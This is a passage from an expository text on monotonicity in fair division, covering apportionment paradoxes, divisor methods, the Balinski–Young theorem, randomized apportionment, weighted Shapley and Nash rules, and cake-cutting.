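Population monotonicity implies house monotonicity. If populations stay the same and the parliament grows, some state must gain a seat. If another state lost one, the rule would violate population monotonicity, since neither state grew relative to the other. With anonymity, population monotonicity also implies order preservation, by Turnovec's swap argument applied to populations instead of weights.

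### The Alabama paradox

Alexander Hamilton proposed the simplest method in 1792. Each state first gets its exact share rounded down, and the remaining seats go to the states with the largest remainders. The method satisfies quota and order preservation, but it violates house monotonicity:

| Population | Exact share of 10 seats | Seats | Exact share of 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
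| 6 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |

With 10 seats, one remains after rounding down, and it goes to the small state, which has the largest remainder. With 11 seats, two remain, but both large states have larger remainders than the small one, which loses its second seat.

This happened in the United States after the 1880 census, when the chief clerk of the Census Office calculated the apportionment for every House size from 275 to 350. Caulfield, in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress*, reports that Alabama would have had 8 seats in a House of 299 but only 7 in a House of 300. The extra seat raised every state's exact share by the same percentage, so larger states' shares grew by more. Alabama's share rose from 7.646 to 7.671, Texas's from 9.640 to 9.672 and Illinois's from 18.640 to 18.702. Alabama's remainder was the largest of the three at 299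 and the smallest at 300, so Texas and Illinois each gained a seat and Alabama lost one.

### The population paradox

Hamilton's method can also move a seat between two states when only a third state changes. Suppose states A, B and C have populations of 655, 150 and 195 and share 10 seats. Their exact shares are 6.55, 1.50 and 1.95, so they get 7, 1 and 2 seats. If C grows to 215, the shares become 6.42, 1.47 and 2.11, and the seats become 6, 2 and 2. A loses a seat to B although neither state's population changed. A would still lose that seat to B if, in addition to C's growth, A had grown to 656 and B had shrunk to 149.

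Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine, although Virginia grew faster between 1900 and 1901. Virginia gained 19,767 people, or 1.07 per cent, and Maine gained 4,649, or 0.67 per cent. Correa, Gölz and colleagues (2024) note in *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* that such violations led the United States to abandon the method in 1901 and Germany to do so in 2008.

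Hamilton's method satisfies the closest counterpart of Turnovec's axiom for voting. With a fixed number of seats, a state does not lose a seat if its exact share rises and no other state's does. Its remainder either rises or turns into a guaranteed seat. Another state's remainder can overtake it only if that state's share falls below a whole number, which frees at least one more seat to hand out. In *The Theory of Apportionment*, Balinski and Young (1980) consider a similar axiom, in which only one state's population grows, and object that such changes hardly ever occur in practice.

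They also reject the stronger requirement that a state never lose a seat when its exact share rises, whatever happens to the other states. With three or more states, no reasonable method can satisfy it, unless there are no seats or exactly one per state. Suppose three equal states share one seat. By symmetry, any of them could get it, so the requirement would give the seat to any state whose exact share is above 1/3. But two states can both be slightly above 1/3, and there is only one seat.

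### Divisor methods

A divisor method has three steps:

1. Choose a divisor, meaning a number of people per seat, and divide every population by it.
2. Round each result by a fixed rule.
3. If the rounded numbers add up to too many seats, raise the divisor, and if they add up to too few, lower it.

The methods differ only in the rounding rule. The table shows how the five traditional methods divide 36 seats among six states with exact shares of 9.99, 9.06, 7.18, 5.26, 3.32 and 1.19, an example from Balinski and Young.

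| Method | Point between a and a + 1 where rounding up begins | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | a (always round up) | 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, **2** |
| Dean | a(a + 1)/(a + ½) | 10, 9, 7, 5, **4**, 1 |
| Hill | √(a(a + 1)) | 10, 9, 7, **6**, 3, 1 |
| Webster | a + ½ | 10, 9, **8**, 5, 3, 1 |
| Jefferson | a + 1 (always round down) | **11**, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |

The methods agree on 35 seats, but the last seat goes to one of five states depending on the method. Jefferson's method violates quota here, because the largest state gets 11 seats when its exact share is 9.99.

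Every divisor method is population monotone. If state i loses a seat, its quotient (its population divided by the divisor) must have fallen, and if state j gains one, its quotient must have risen. Both states have the same divisor, so i must have shrunk relative to j. The only exception is a tie, when either allocation is acceptable. This argument holds even if the number of seats changes, so divisor methods also avoid the Alabama paradox. For populations of 6, 6 and 2, Hill's method gives 4, 4 and 2 of 10 seats, as Hamilton's does, but the eleventh seat goes to one of the large states and the small one keeps both seats.

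Balinski and Young prove that no other methods are population monotone, given a few basic requirements. The method must be anonymous, and multiplying all populations by the same number must not change the allocation. States must get their exact shares when these are all whole numbers, and a technical condition covers ties.

Monotonicity therefore narrows the choice to divisor methods but does not select one. Balinski and Young prefer Webster's because it is the least biased. Over 19 US censuses, it favoured small states over large ones by 0.26 per cent on average, compared with 3.38 per cent for Hill's method, which Congress adopted in 1941. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Germany and New Zealand use Webster's method to divide seats among parties, while Spain and Brazil use Jefferson's.

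### The Balinski–Young theorem

The theorem applies when there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states. In that case, no method that meets the basic requirements above satisfies both quota and population monotonicity, even if the number of seats never changes.

The proof compares two sets of populations. In this version, four states share seven seats, and there are 600 people per seat.

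| State | Population before | Exact share | Population after | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,006 | 5.01 | 2,394 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.67 | 1,197 | 1.995 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.67 | 303 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 394 | 0.66 | 306 | 0.51 |

Before the change, state 1 must get at least 5 seats by quota, which leaves at most 2 for the other three states. By order preservation, state 4, the smallest, gets none. After the change, state 1 can get at most 4 seats and state 2 at most 2, so states 3 and 4 get at least one between them. By order preservation, state 4 gets one. State 1 has lost a seat and state 4 has gained one, even though state 1 shrank by 20 per cent and state 4 by 22 per cent, so that state 1 grew relative to state 4.

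For larger problems, we can add states whose exact shares are whole numbers. Each added state needs at least one seat, which explains the condition on the number of seats. Every divisor method satisfies quota with two states, but only Webster's always does with three.

The proof assumes order preservation, which is reasonable for a fixed method but not for each outcome of a lottery. If a lottery awards a single seat, small states must sometimes win it. Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the conflict for five states without order preservation or any other added assumption. Suppose state 1 has 824 people, four small states have 44 each, and the five states share 10 seats. State 1's exact share is 8.24, so it gets 8 or 9 seats.

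- If it gets 9, one small state gets the last seat. Let that state grow to 222 people. By quota, state 1 now gets at most 7 seats and the growing state at most 2, so another small state gains a seat while state 1 loses at least two.
- If it gets 8, two small states get a seat each. Let the other two shrink to one person each. State 1's exact share rises to 9.02, so it gains a seat, and at least one of the two small states that had a seat loses it.

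In both cases, a seat moves between two states whose populations have not changed.

That left open the case of four states without extra assumptions. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible*, proves that the conflict occurs there too if population monotonicity also compares parliaments of different sizes. The proof uses parliaments of 3, 5, 8 and 10 seats and three two-way choices, A, B and C. The axioms require A to match B, B to match C, and C to differ from A. It is still unknown whether four states can avoid the conflict when the number of seats is fixed.

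### Quota with house monotonicity

A method can satisfy both quota and house monotonicity, the weaker of the two global axioms. Balinski and Young's Quota method assigns seats one at a time, so no state loses a seat as the house grows. Each seat goes to the state with the largest value of population/(seats so far + 1), as in Jefferson's method, excluding any state that the seat would take above its exact share rounded up. Balinski and Young prove that no state falls below its exact share rounded down.

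The Quota method still has the population paradox. If four states have populations of 501, 394, 156 and 149, they get 6, 5, 1 and 1 of 13 seats. If the second state grows to 400 and the others do not change, the second state loses a seat to the third, and the seats become 6, 4, 2 and 1. The growth lowers the first state's exact share of 12 seats to just below 5, so the first state cannot take the twelfth seat as its sixth. The third state takes that seat, and the first state then takes the thirteenth, which had gone to the second before.

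| Method | Order preservation | Quota | House monotonicity | Population monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | yes | yes | no | no |
| Quota method | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Webster | yes | up to three states | yes | yes |
| Other divisor methods | yes | up to two states | yes | yes |

The theorem does not establish how often the two axioms conflict in practice. Balinski and Young consider quota violations under Webster's method extremely unlikely with realistic populations. They also doubt that quota is always fair, since keeping a large state within its quota can take a seat from a small state that needs it more. Both points favour giving up quota rather than population monotonicity.

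### Rounding by lottery

In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed rounding exact shares at random. A party with an exact share of 8.4 gets 8 seats with probability 60 per cent and 9 with probability 40 per cent, so its average is exactly 8.4. The result always satisfies quota. Average seats rise and fall with exact shares, so they satisfy even the strong axiom that no reasonable fixed method can. Small counting errors also matter less. New York lost its 27th seat in 2020 because it was 89 residents short, but under a lottery those residents would have changed its average by only 0.0001 of a seat.

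Individual outcomes can be paradoxical even when the averages are monotonic. Gölz and colleagues choose a complete method by lottery, which then applies to all populations and numbers of seats. They require every method that could be drawn to be monotonic. Otherwise, a state could undercount its residents in the census and reveal the true number after the draw if that would gain it a seat.

By this standard, no lottery can combine quota with population monotonicity, because no method satisfies both. Gölz and colleagues construct a lottery that satisfies quota and house monotonicity and gives each state its exact share on average. This is difficult because some divisions that satisfy quota leave no way to add a seat without breaking quota or house monotonicity. Suppose states with populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2 share two seats, and the two small states get one each. With three seats, both large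 states have an exact share of 1, so each must get a seat. Only one seat is new, so a small state would have to lose its seat.

Their method, cumulative rounding, avoids dead ends by drawing a whole sequence of seats together. Each seat goes to a state with probability equal to its fraction of the population. The draws depend on one another, so after any number of seats every state has its exact share rounded up or down. A larger parliament uses more of the same sequence, so no state loses a seat when parliament grows. Cembrano and colleagues use network flows to describe all lotteries with these three properties.

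Population monotonicity becomes possible if we relax one of the other requirements:

- Without quota, Gölz and colleagues give each state its own random rounding points in a divisor method. For any given populations, this is equivalent to drawing each seat independently, so a state can end up far from its exact share.
- Cembrano and colleagues keep quota but let the size of the parliament vary slightly. Each state gets its exact share rounded down, plus another seat with probability equal to its remainder. If each state has its own random rounding point, it can lose a seat only if its exact share falls and gain one only if its share rises, which rules out the population paradox.

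### Coalitions of parties

Parties also care about the seats they win together, and a lottery that gives each party the right number of seats on average can still produce strange results for a coalition. In an example by Correa and colleagues, six parties share 11 seats, with 100 voters per seat. Three left-wing parties have 110, 210 and 70 votes, so they are sure of three seats and need all three remaining seats for a majority. Grimmett's method lines up the parties' remainders end to end as intervals, shifts them all by the same random amount, and gives a seat to each party whose interval then contains a whole number. Two of the left-wing intervals are too close together for both to contain a whole number, so the left cannot win a majority.

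Then 60 voters switch from the third left-wing party to parties on the right. All three left-wing remainders are now 0.1, and their intervals are exactly one unit apart. With probability 1/10, all three intervals contain a whole number at once, so the left has gained a chance of a majority by losing votes.

Correa and colleagues propose threshold monotonicity to rule this out. It requires that a coalition's chance of reaching any given number of seats not fall if no exact share inside the coalition falls and none outside it rises. They conjectured that a sampling method Sampford published in 1967 satisfies this axiom, and Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) proved it in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*. The method draws one party for each remaining seat. In one of the draws, a party's chance is proportional to its remainder r, and in the others to r/(1 − r). If any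 party is drawn twice, the procedure starts again. In the example, the left's chance of a majority falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 84,000 when it loses the 60 votes.

A version closer to population monotonicity compares a coalition whose members all gain with a separate coalition whose members all lose, and places no restriction on the other parties. It requires that, for at least one of the two coalitions, the chances move in the expected direction at every number of seats. Aziz and colleagues prove that with seven or more parties, no lottery satisfies this axiom together with quota and exact average shares.

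Their proof for seven parties uses two seats, a large party with an exact share of 3/5 and six small parties with 7/30 each. Suppose that two pairs of small parties, with no party in common, could each win both seats. If the large party becomes almost certain of a seat, while one pair's share rises slightly and the other's falls slightly, each pair's chance of winning both seats becomes tiny. The growing pair is then less likely to win two seats, and the shrinking pair is more likely to win at least one. Monotonicity rules this out, so any two pairs that can win both seats must have a member in common. Either all such pairs include the same party, or they all come from the same three parties. Small parties win both seats with probability 2/5, so the first case requires one party with a share of at least 2/5, and the second requires three parties whose shares add up to at least 4/5. The small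 parties' shares are too low for either.

Sampford's method also violates house monotonicity as Gölz and colleagues define it. It gives every division that satisfies quota a positive probability, including dead ends such as the one with populations of 1, 2, 1 and 2. Correa and colleagues show that every lottery that can produce all the divisions satisfying quota has the same problem.

### Gaining a seat but losing power

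None of these axioms protects a party's voting power. Suppose three parties have 51, 35 and 14 per cent of the votes, and Webster's method divides the seats. In a parliament of five, they get 2, 2 and 1 seats, so any two have a majority and all three have equal power. In a parliament of nine, they get 5, 3 and 1. The second party has gained a seat, as house monotonicity allows, but it has no power because the first now has a majority alone. As in the redistributions of voting weight discussed earlier, a party loses power because another gains more.

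## Can a larger entitlement or more goods leave someone worse off?

Participants may deserve different shares for reasons other than what they contribute. For example, one partner may have more responsibility than another, or one party in a coalition government may have won more votes. An allocation rule can represent such differences by giving each participant a weight. Under some well-known rules, a participant can end up worse off when their weight increases. Participants can also end up worse off when there are more goods to divide, even if everyone wants more.

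### When a heavier player gets less

In his 1953 doctoral thesis, Shapley proposed a weighted version of his value to allow for differences in, for example, bargaining ability. Casajus and Kramm (2022), in *The Dual Lovász-Shapley Value and the Shapley2 Value*, note that these weights affect how the players divide their earnings but not the total they earn.

The weighted value uses the same breakdown into unanimity games as the proof of Young's theorem. A group's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. A positive dividend is a surplus and a negative one is a deficit. The group's members share the dividend in proportion to their weights, so equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

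Suppose three players have one vote each and decide by simple majority how to divide a prize of 1. Each pair can win, so each pair has a dividend of 1. All three together can also win only 1, so their dividend is 1 − 3 = −2. If player 1 has weight w and the others have weight 1, then

Player 1's share = 2w/(w + 1) − 2w/(w + 2)

The share is 1/3 when w is 1, rises slightly, returns to 1/3 when w is 2, and falls to 4/15 when w is 4. It tends to 0 as w grows, because a very heavy player takes almost all of two surpluses of 1 but also bears almost all of a deficit of 2.

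Guillermo Owen pointed out this problem in 1968. *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) explains that Owen showed the weights measure how slow players are to join, not how powerful they are. The weighted value averages marginal contributions over random orders of arrival, which are not equally likely. We draw the last player to arrive with probabilities proportional to weight, then draw the second-to-last from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. In the majority game, the second player to arrive is pivotal. A very heavy player nearly always arrives third, when the other two have already won.

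More weight does help in convex games, where joining a larger group never reduces a player's contribution. If only player 1's weight rises, player 1 tends to arrive later, after the same players as before and perhaps some others, so its average contribution cannot fall. For example, suppose each pair can still earn 1 but all three players together can earn 2. The deficit is then only 1, and player 1's share rises from 2/3 to 14/15 as its weight rises from 1 to 4. In games where contributions never rise as the group grows, extra weight never helps.

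Some recent work on machine learning deliberately uses weights to make some players arrive later. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, divide credit for a model's performance among the sources of its training data. The ordinary Shapley value gives an original data set and an exact copy the same credit. If either data set alone is enough and the copy has nine times the original's weight, the copy arrives second nine times out of ten and gets a tenth of the credit. Lee, Liu and colleagues also recommend varying one contributor's weight to see how much its credit depends on it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, extend the method to cases where the evidence about who should come first is uncertain or contains cycles.

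### Can we repair the weighted Shapley value?

Haeringer (2006) proposes that players still share surpluses in proportion to their weights but share deficits in proportion to the inverses of their weights. A heavier player then takes more of each surplus and bears less of each deficit, so gaining weight never lowers its payoff.

In the majority game, player 1's share becomes 2w/(w + 1) − 2/(2w + 1). This share always rises with w, but at w = 4 it is about 1.38, more than the whole prize. The other two players each get about −0.19, although neither ever reduces what a group can earn by joining it.

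Haeringer's version is therefore not strongly monotonic. The players who get less than 0 make no negative contributions, and they would get 0 in a game where no group could earn anything, so strong monotonicity would require them to get at least 0 here. The original weighted value is strongly monotonic because it averages a player's contributions over orders whose probabilities depend only on the weights. Unlike Haeringer's version, however, it doesn't always reward a player for having more weight.

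Manuel and Martín (2020), in *A Monotonic Weighted Shapley Value*, instead treat weights as players' willingness to cooperate, and adjust each group's dividend for the willingness of its members. Their value is monotonic in the weights if two separate groups never earn less by combining. However, the shares need not add up to what the players could earn by cooperating fully, so the rule is not efficient. That makes sense when a player's reluctance wastes part of the available gains, but not when the weights represent entitlements to a fixed sum.

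### The weighted Nash product

The weighted Nash solution never penalises a player for gaining weight. It chooses the option that maximises the product of the players' utilities, each raised to the power of that player's weight:

Weighted Nash product = u1^w1 × u2^w2 × ... × un^wn

Suppose player 1's weight rises by d and the other weights stay the same. Let x be the rule's choice before the change and y its choice after, and suppose player 1 has lower utility in y than in x. The old product was at least as high for x as for y. The new product is the old one multiplied by player 1's utility to the power d, and this factor is larger for x. So the new product is strictly higher for x than for y, and the rule could not have chosen y.

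The proof only compares two options, so it makes no assumption about what the players are dividing or how they value it. The goods may be divisible or indivisible, and they may be worth more together than apart.

Ties do not matter as long as the highest product is positive. If the highest product is zero, for example when there are fewer goods than people, every option has the same product and the rule needs another way to choose. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, first select a largest possible set of people who can all have positive utility, regardless of weight, and then maximise the product for that set. The proof applies within the set. Some other tie-breaks, such as giving a single item to the person with the smallest weight, would violate monotonicity.

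The guarantee does not cover a player who receives weight from someone else. Suppose three players choose between option A, with utilities of 2, 4 and 1, and option B, with utilities of 1, 1 and 4. With weights of 1, 3 and 3, the products are 128 for A and 64 for B, so the rule chooses A. If player 2 gives player 1 two units of weight, the weights become 3, 1 and 3. The product for A falls to 32, and the rule chooses B. Player 1's utility falls from 2 to 1 despite its greater weight, because that weight came from player 2, who preferred A more strongly. The rule therefore violates the counterpart of the transfer postulate when players choose a common outcome.

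### Taking turns to choose ministries

Parties in a coalition government have to divide ministries, which are indivisible and which each party values differently. Northern Ireland and Denmark have used picking orders, in which the parties take turns to choose a ministry. Any divisor method for apportioning seats can produce such an order, with a party picking a ministry each time the method would give it a seat.

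Chakraborty and colleagues test the five traditional divisor methods, assuming that each party always takes the ministry it values most among those left, and that the value of several ministries is the sum of their separate values. With two parties, a party never loses by gaining weight. With three, it can lose under all five methods. Suppose the parties value five ministries as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
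|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Party 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If the parties' weights are 11, 6 and 5, Jefferson's method gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. Party 1 gets A, C and D, for a total of 25. If its weight rises to 13, the order becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. Party 1 still has three picks, and its second pick comes earlier, but it now gets A, B and E, which are worth only 19.

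Party 1 takes B with its earlier pick, so party 2 takes D instead of B. Party 3 then takes C, which party 1 had before, leaving only E. Party 1 could still have got 25 by choosing C second, but it would need to know the other parties' preferences to see this. Steven Brams and Todd Kaplan had already shown in 2004 that picking earlier can hurt one of three parties even when everyone chooses strategically.

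If the ministries were identical, only the number of picks would matter, and under a divisor method a party never gets fewer picks when only its weight rises. The problem arises because the ministries differ and one party's choice affects what a third party takes.

Divisor methods satisfy resource monotonicity, so adding goods leaves nobody worse off. They also satisfy population monotonicity, which for goods means that no existing participant gains when a new person arrives and the goods stay the same.

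An extra ministry adds one pick at the end of the order and leaves the earlier picks in place. At each earlier turn, the party choosing has available every ministry it would have had without the extra one, and perhaps one more. It takes either the same ministry it would have taken or the additional one, which leaves all the old options for the next party. So no party gets a worse ministry at any turn.

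Similarly, when a new party joins, its picks come between the existing ones without changing their order. No existing party then has a better choice at any of its turns than before, and some may lose late picks.

Balinski and Young's Quota method also gives a picking order, but the order is not population monotonic. Suppose four parties with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 share three ministries. Party 1 values them at 2, 1 and 0, and the other three parties want only the second one. The order is 1, 2, 1, so party 1 gets the first and third ministries, worth 2 in total. If a fifth party with weight 2 joins and wants only the third ministry, the order becomes 1, 5, 1. Party 1 now gets the first two ministries, worth 3, because the newcomer has taken the turn of party 2, which wanted the second ministry.

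### Fairness with unequal entitlements

The five divisor methods differ in fairness but not in monotonicity. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that Adams's method is the only divisor method that ensures nobody envies anyone else, after adjusting for weight, once we remove a single item from the other person's share. Jefferson's is the only one that guarantees everyone at least their proportional share of the total value, less the value of one item.

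No rule satisfies both criteria. If there are as many items as people and everyone wants all of them, the first criterion requires that each person get one item. But if one person's weight is large enough, the second requires that this person get all or all but one of the items.

*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) defines a range of standards between the two criteria. Each standard removes a fraction x of one item's value from the other person's share and adds the rest to one's own. For each x, exactly one divisor method meets the standard. It gives the next pick to the person with the lowest (picks so far + 1 − x)/weight. This is Adams's method when x is 1, Webster's when x is 1/2 and Jefferson's when x is 0. The choice of picking order therefore depends on how we want to treat the unavoidable unfairness of a single item.

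Picking orders can be inefficient because they use only people's rankings of the items. Suppose two people rank six items in the same order. The first values them at 100, 99, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the second at 100, 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95. If they take turns, each gets one of the top two items. Both would be better off if the first person took the top two and the second took the other four.

### More goods under the Nash product

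Maximising the Nash product avoids this inefficiency, but Chakraborty and colleagues show that it violates both resource and population monotonicity for indivisible goods, even with equal weights. In their example, two people value four items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When only the first three items are available, person 1 gets items 1 and 3, worth 5, and person 2 gets item 2, worth 2, for a product of 10. When item 4 becomes available, the highest product is 16. Person 1 then gets items 3 and 4 and person 2 gets items 1 and 2, so each has a total of 4. Adding item 4 therefore leaves person 1 worse off by 1.

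The loss occurs because item 1 must go entirely to one person. If the items were divisible, person 1 would get two thirds of item 1 before the change and one third after it, and person 2 would get the rest. Person 1's total would rise from 4 to 5 and person 2's from about 2.7 to 3.3.

An extra person can also help someone under this rule. In another example, person 1's total rises from 5 to 6 when a third person joins, even though the items stay the same.

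| Rule for indivisible goods | Gaining weight never hurts | More goods hurt nobody | A newcomer helps nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five traditional divisor methods | only with two people | yes | yes |
| Quota method | only with two people | yes | no |
| Weighted Nash product | yes | no | no |

A rule that ignores the weights and lets people take turns in a fixed order easily satisfies all three axioms. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether any rule can satisfy all three and also meet a reasonable standard of weighted fairness. Even for equal weights, they know of no rule that is Pareto optimal, limits envy to one item, and satisfies either resource or population monotonicity.

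### Growth that has to hurt someone

Divisible goods do not always avoid the problem. Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, proved that no rule for dividing several goods can satisfy three requirements for all standard preferences:

- Pareto optimality.
- Resource monotonicity.
- Individual rationality from equal division: everyone is at least as well off as they would be with an equal share of every good.

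In a small example of the conflict, a baker and a neighbour share 12 litres of milk and 4 kilos of flour. The baker needs a litre of milk for each kilo of flour, and the neighbour wants only milk. The baker can use at most 4 litres of milk, so the neighbour gets at least 8 in any Pareto-optimal division.

Now suppose there are 12 kilos of flour. With equal shares, the baker would have 6 kilos and 6 litres and could use all of it. The third requirement therefore guarantees the baker at least 6 litres, which leaves at most 6 for the neighbour. The neighbour does not want flour, but loses at least 2 litres because there is more of it.

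Any two of the three requirements are compatible. Equal division satisfies the last two but violates the first, because it wastes milk on the baker when flour is scarce. Always giving everything to the same person satisfies the first two. Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes satisfies the first and third. Under this rule, everyone gets the same imaginary income and buys what they like best at prices that match demand to supply.

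The neighbour loses because extra flour raises the price of milk. Suppose each person has $24. At first, milk costs $3 a litre and flour $3 a kilo, so the neighbour buys 8 litres of milk and the baker buys 4 litres of milk and 4 kilos of flour. When there are 12 kilos of flour, flour is free, so the baker can spend the whole $24 on milk, and the price of milk rises to $4. Each person now buys 6 litres.

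The neighbour could complain that growth should benefit everyone, as resource monotonicity requires. The baker could reply that the extra flour makes an equal share of the milk more useful. Both appeal to fairness, so we cannot use the theorem to decide which requirement to give up.

### Dividing a cake

The conflict disappears if goods are divisible and each person's values are additive, meaning that a collection is worth the sum of the values of its parts. The baker's values are not additive, because flour makes milk more useful.

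Researchers often study additive values through cake-cutting, in which people divide something, such as land or broadcasting time, whose parts they value differently. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, prove that maximising the Nash product satisfies both resource and population monotonicity in this model. The resulting division is also Pareto optimal, and nobody prefers anyone else's share. It is therefore proportional, meaning that each of n people values their own share at no less than 1/n of the whole cake.

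They also show that the Nash solution is the same as a strong form of competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which everyone buys only the parts that give them the most value for money. When the cake grows, the price of the old cake cannot rise. Suppose some of its parts did become more expensive. Anyone who now buys any of these parts would have found them an even better buy before, compared with the rest of the old cake, and so must have spent their whole income on them. Together, these buyers now pay the full price of the parts, so that price is at most their total income. They spent all of that income on the same parts before, so the old price was at least as high as the new one, which contradicts the assumption.

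The old cake is no more expensive, so everyone can still afford their old share and nobody is worse off. Population monotonicity follows because a departing person's share is like extra cake for everyone else.

The same argument works with unequal incomes. If each person's income equals their weight, the equilibrium maximises the weighted Nash product. So for divisible goods with additive values, the weighted Nash rule satisfies all three monotonicity axioms, including the one about weights.

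Segal-Halevi and Sziklai compare the Nash solution with other rules that maximise the sum of some increasing function of people's values. These rules are resource monotonic if the function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of value counts no more than the last. But only the Nash solution, which uses the logarithm, is also proportional. Maximising total value, for example, gives each part of the cake to whoever values it most, which can leave someone with nothing.

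Rescaling everyone's values so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each person can restore proportionality, but it creates a problem like the normalised Banzhaf index's. If the cake grows by a part that Bob wants and Alice does not, each old part becomes a smaller fraction of Bob's total. This can change how the rule divides a part they both want, even if Bob gets none of the new part. Among rules of this kind that are proportional and always give each person a unique amount of value, only the Nash solution is resource monotonic.

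In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) use monotonicity to defend the competitive rule against its main rival, the egalitarian rule. Besides resource monotonicity, they propose that raising one's bid for a good should never reduce one's share of it.

Many familiar procedures can leave someone worse off when there is more to divide. In cut-and-choose, Alice cuts the cake into two parts that she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Suppose Alice values four slices at 1 each, and Bob values them at 1, 1, 3 and 3. Alice cuts in the middle, and Bob gets 6. If the cake has a fifth slice at the end, worth 2 to each of them, Alice cuts after the third slice. Each part is then worth 5 to Bob, so he gets 1 less than before whichever he takes.

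### When each person needs one connected piece

The conflict returns if each person can use only a single connected piece, such as a building plot or an uninterrupted period in a meeting room. Two pieces are then worth more if they are adjacent than if they are separated. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017) prove in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* that no rule can be proportional, Pareto optimal and resource monotonic in this case.

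Their example has four slices in a row, and a fifth that appears later:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | New slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At first, a proportional and Pareto-optimal rule must give Alice slice 1, worth 6 to her, and Bob the rest, worth 8 to him. After the cake grows, the whole cake is worth 14 to Alice, so she must get at least 7. Slice 1 is no longer enough, and she needs either slice 4 and the new slice or slices 1, 2 and 3. Bob gets at most 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. As in the flour example, Bob loses because growth raises the share that fairness guarantees to someone else.

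Population monotonicity also conflicts with proportionality and Pareto optimality. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carl divide seven slices:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With all three present, Bob gets slice 6, Carl gets slice 7 and Alice gets everything to the left, worth 7 to her. If Bob leaves, Carl's guarantee rises from a third of the total to half, or 3.5. Slice 7 is worth only 3 to him, so his piece must extend back into slice 4. Alice then gets at most 5, so she loses at least 2 because Bob left.

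Segal-Halevi and Sziklai suggest several compromises:

| Rule for connected pieces | Proportional | Resource monotonic | Population monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each of n people exactly 1/n of their total value and discard what is left | yes | yes | yes |
| Give everyone the same fraction of their total value, and make it as large as possible | yes | no | yes |
| Give everyone the same amount of value, and make it as large as possible | no | yes | yes |
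| Rightmost mark, for two people | yes | yes | not applicable |

The first rule can waste a great deal. The others are weakly Pareto optimal, like the egalitarian bargaining solution. The third also requires us to compare different recipients' valuations, which may be possible if the recipients are firms and we can estimate how much each would earn from the land.

The rightmost mark rule modifies cut-and-choose. Each person marks the point that splits the cake into two parts they value equally. The person whose mark is further to the right cuts there, and the other chooses. In the earlier cut-and-choose example, Bob cuts the original cake and gets 4, while Alice gets about 2.7. When the fifth slice is added, both marks are in the same place, and Bob gets 5 and Alice 3. Both gain, although Bob's 4 from the original cake is less than the 6 he got under ordinary cut-and-choose. The guarantee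 that neither person loses when the cake grows applies only if it grows on the right. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open whether a proportional, resource-monotonic and weakly Pareto-optimal rule exists for more than two people.
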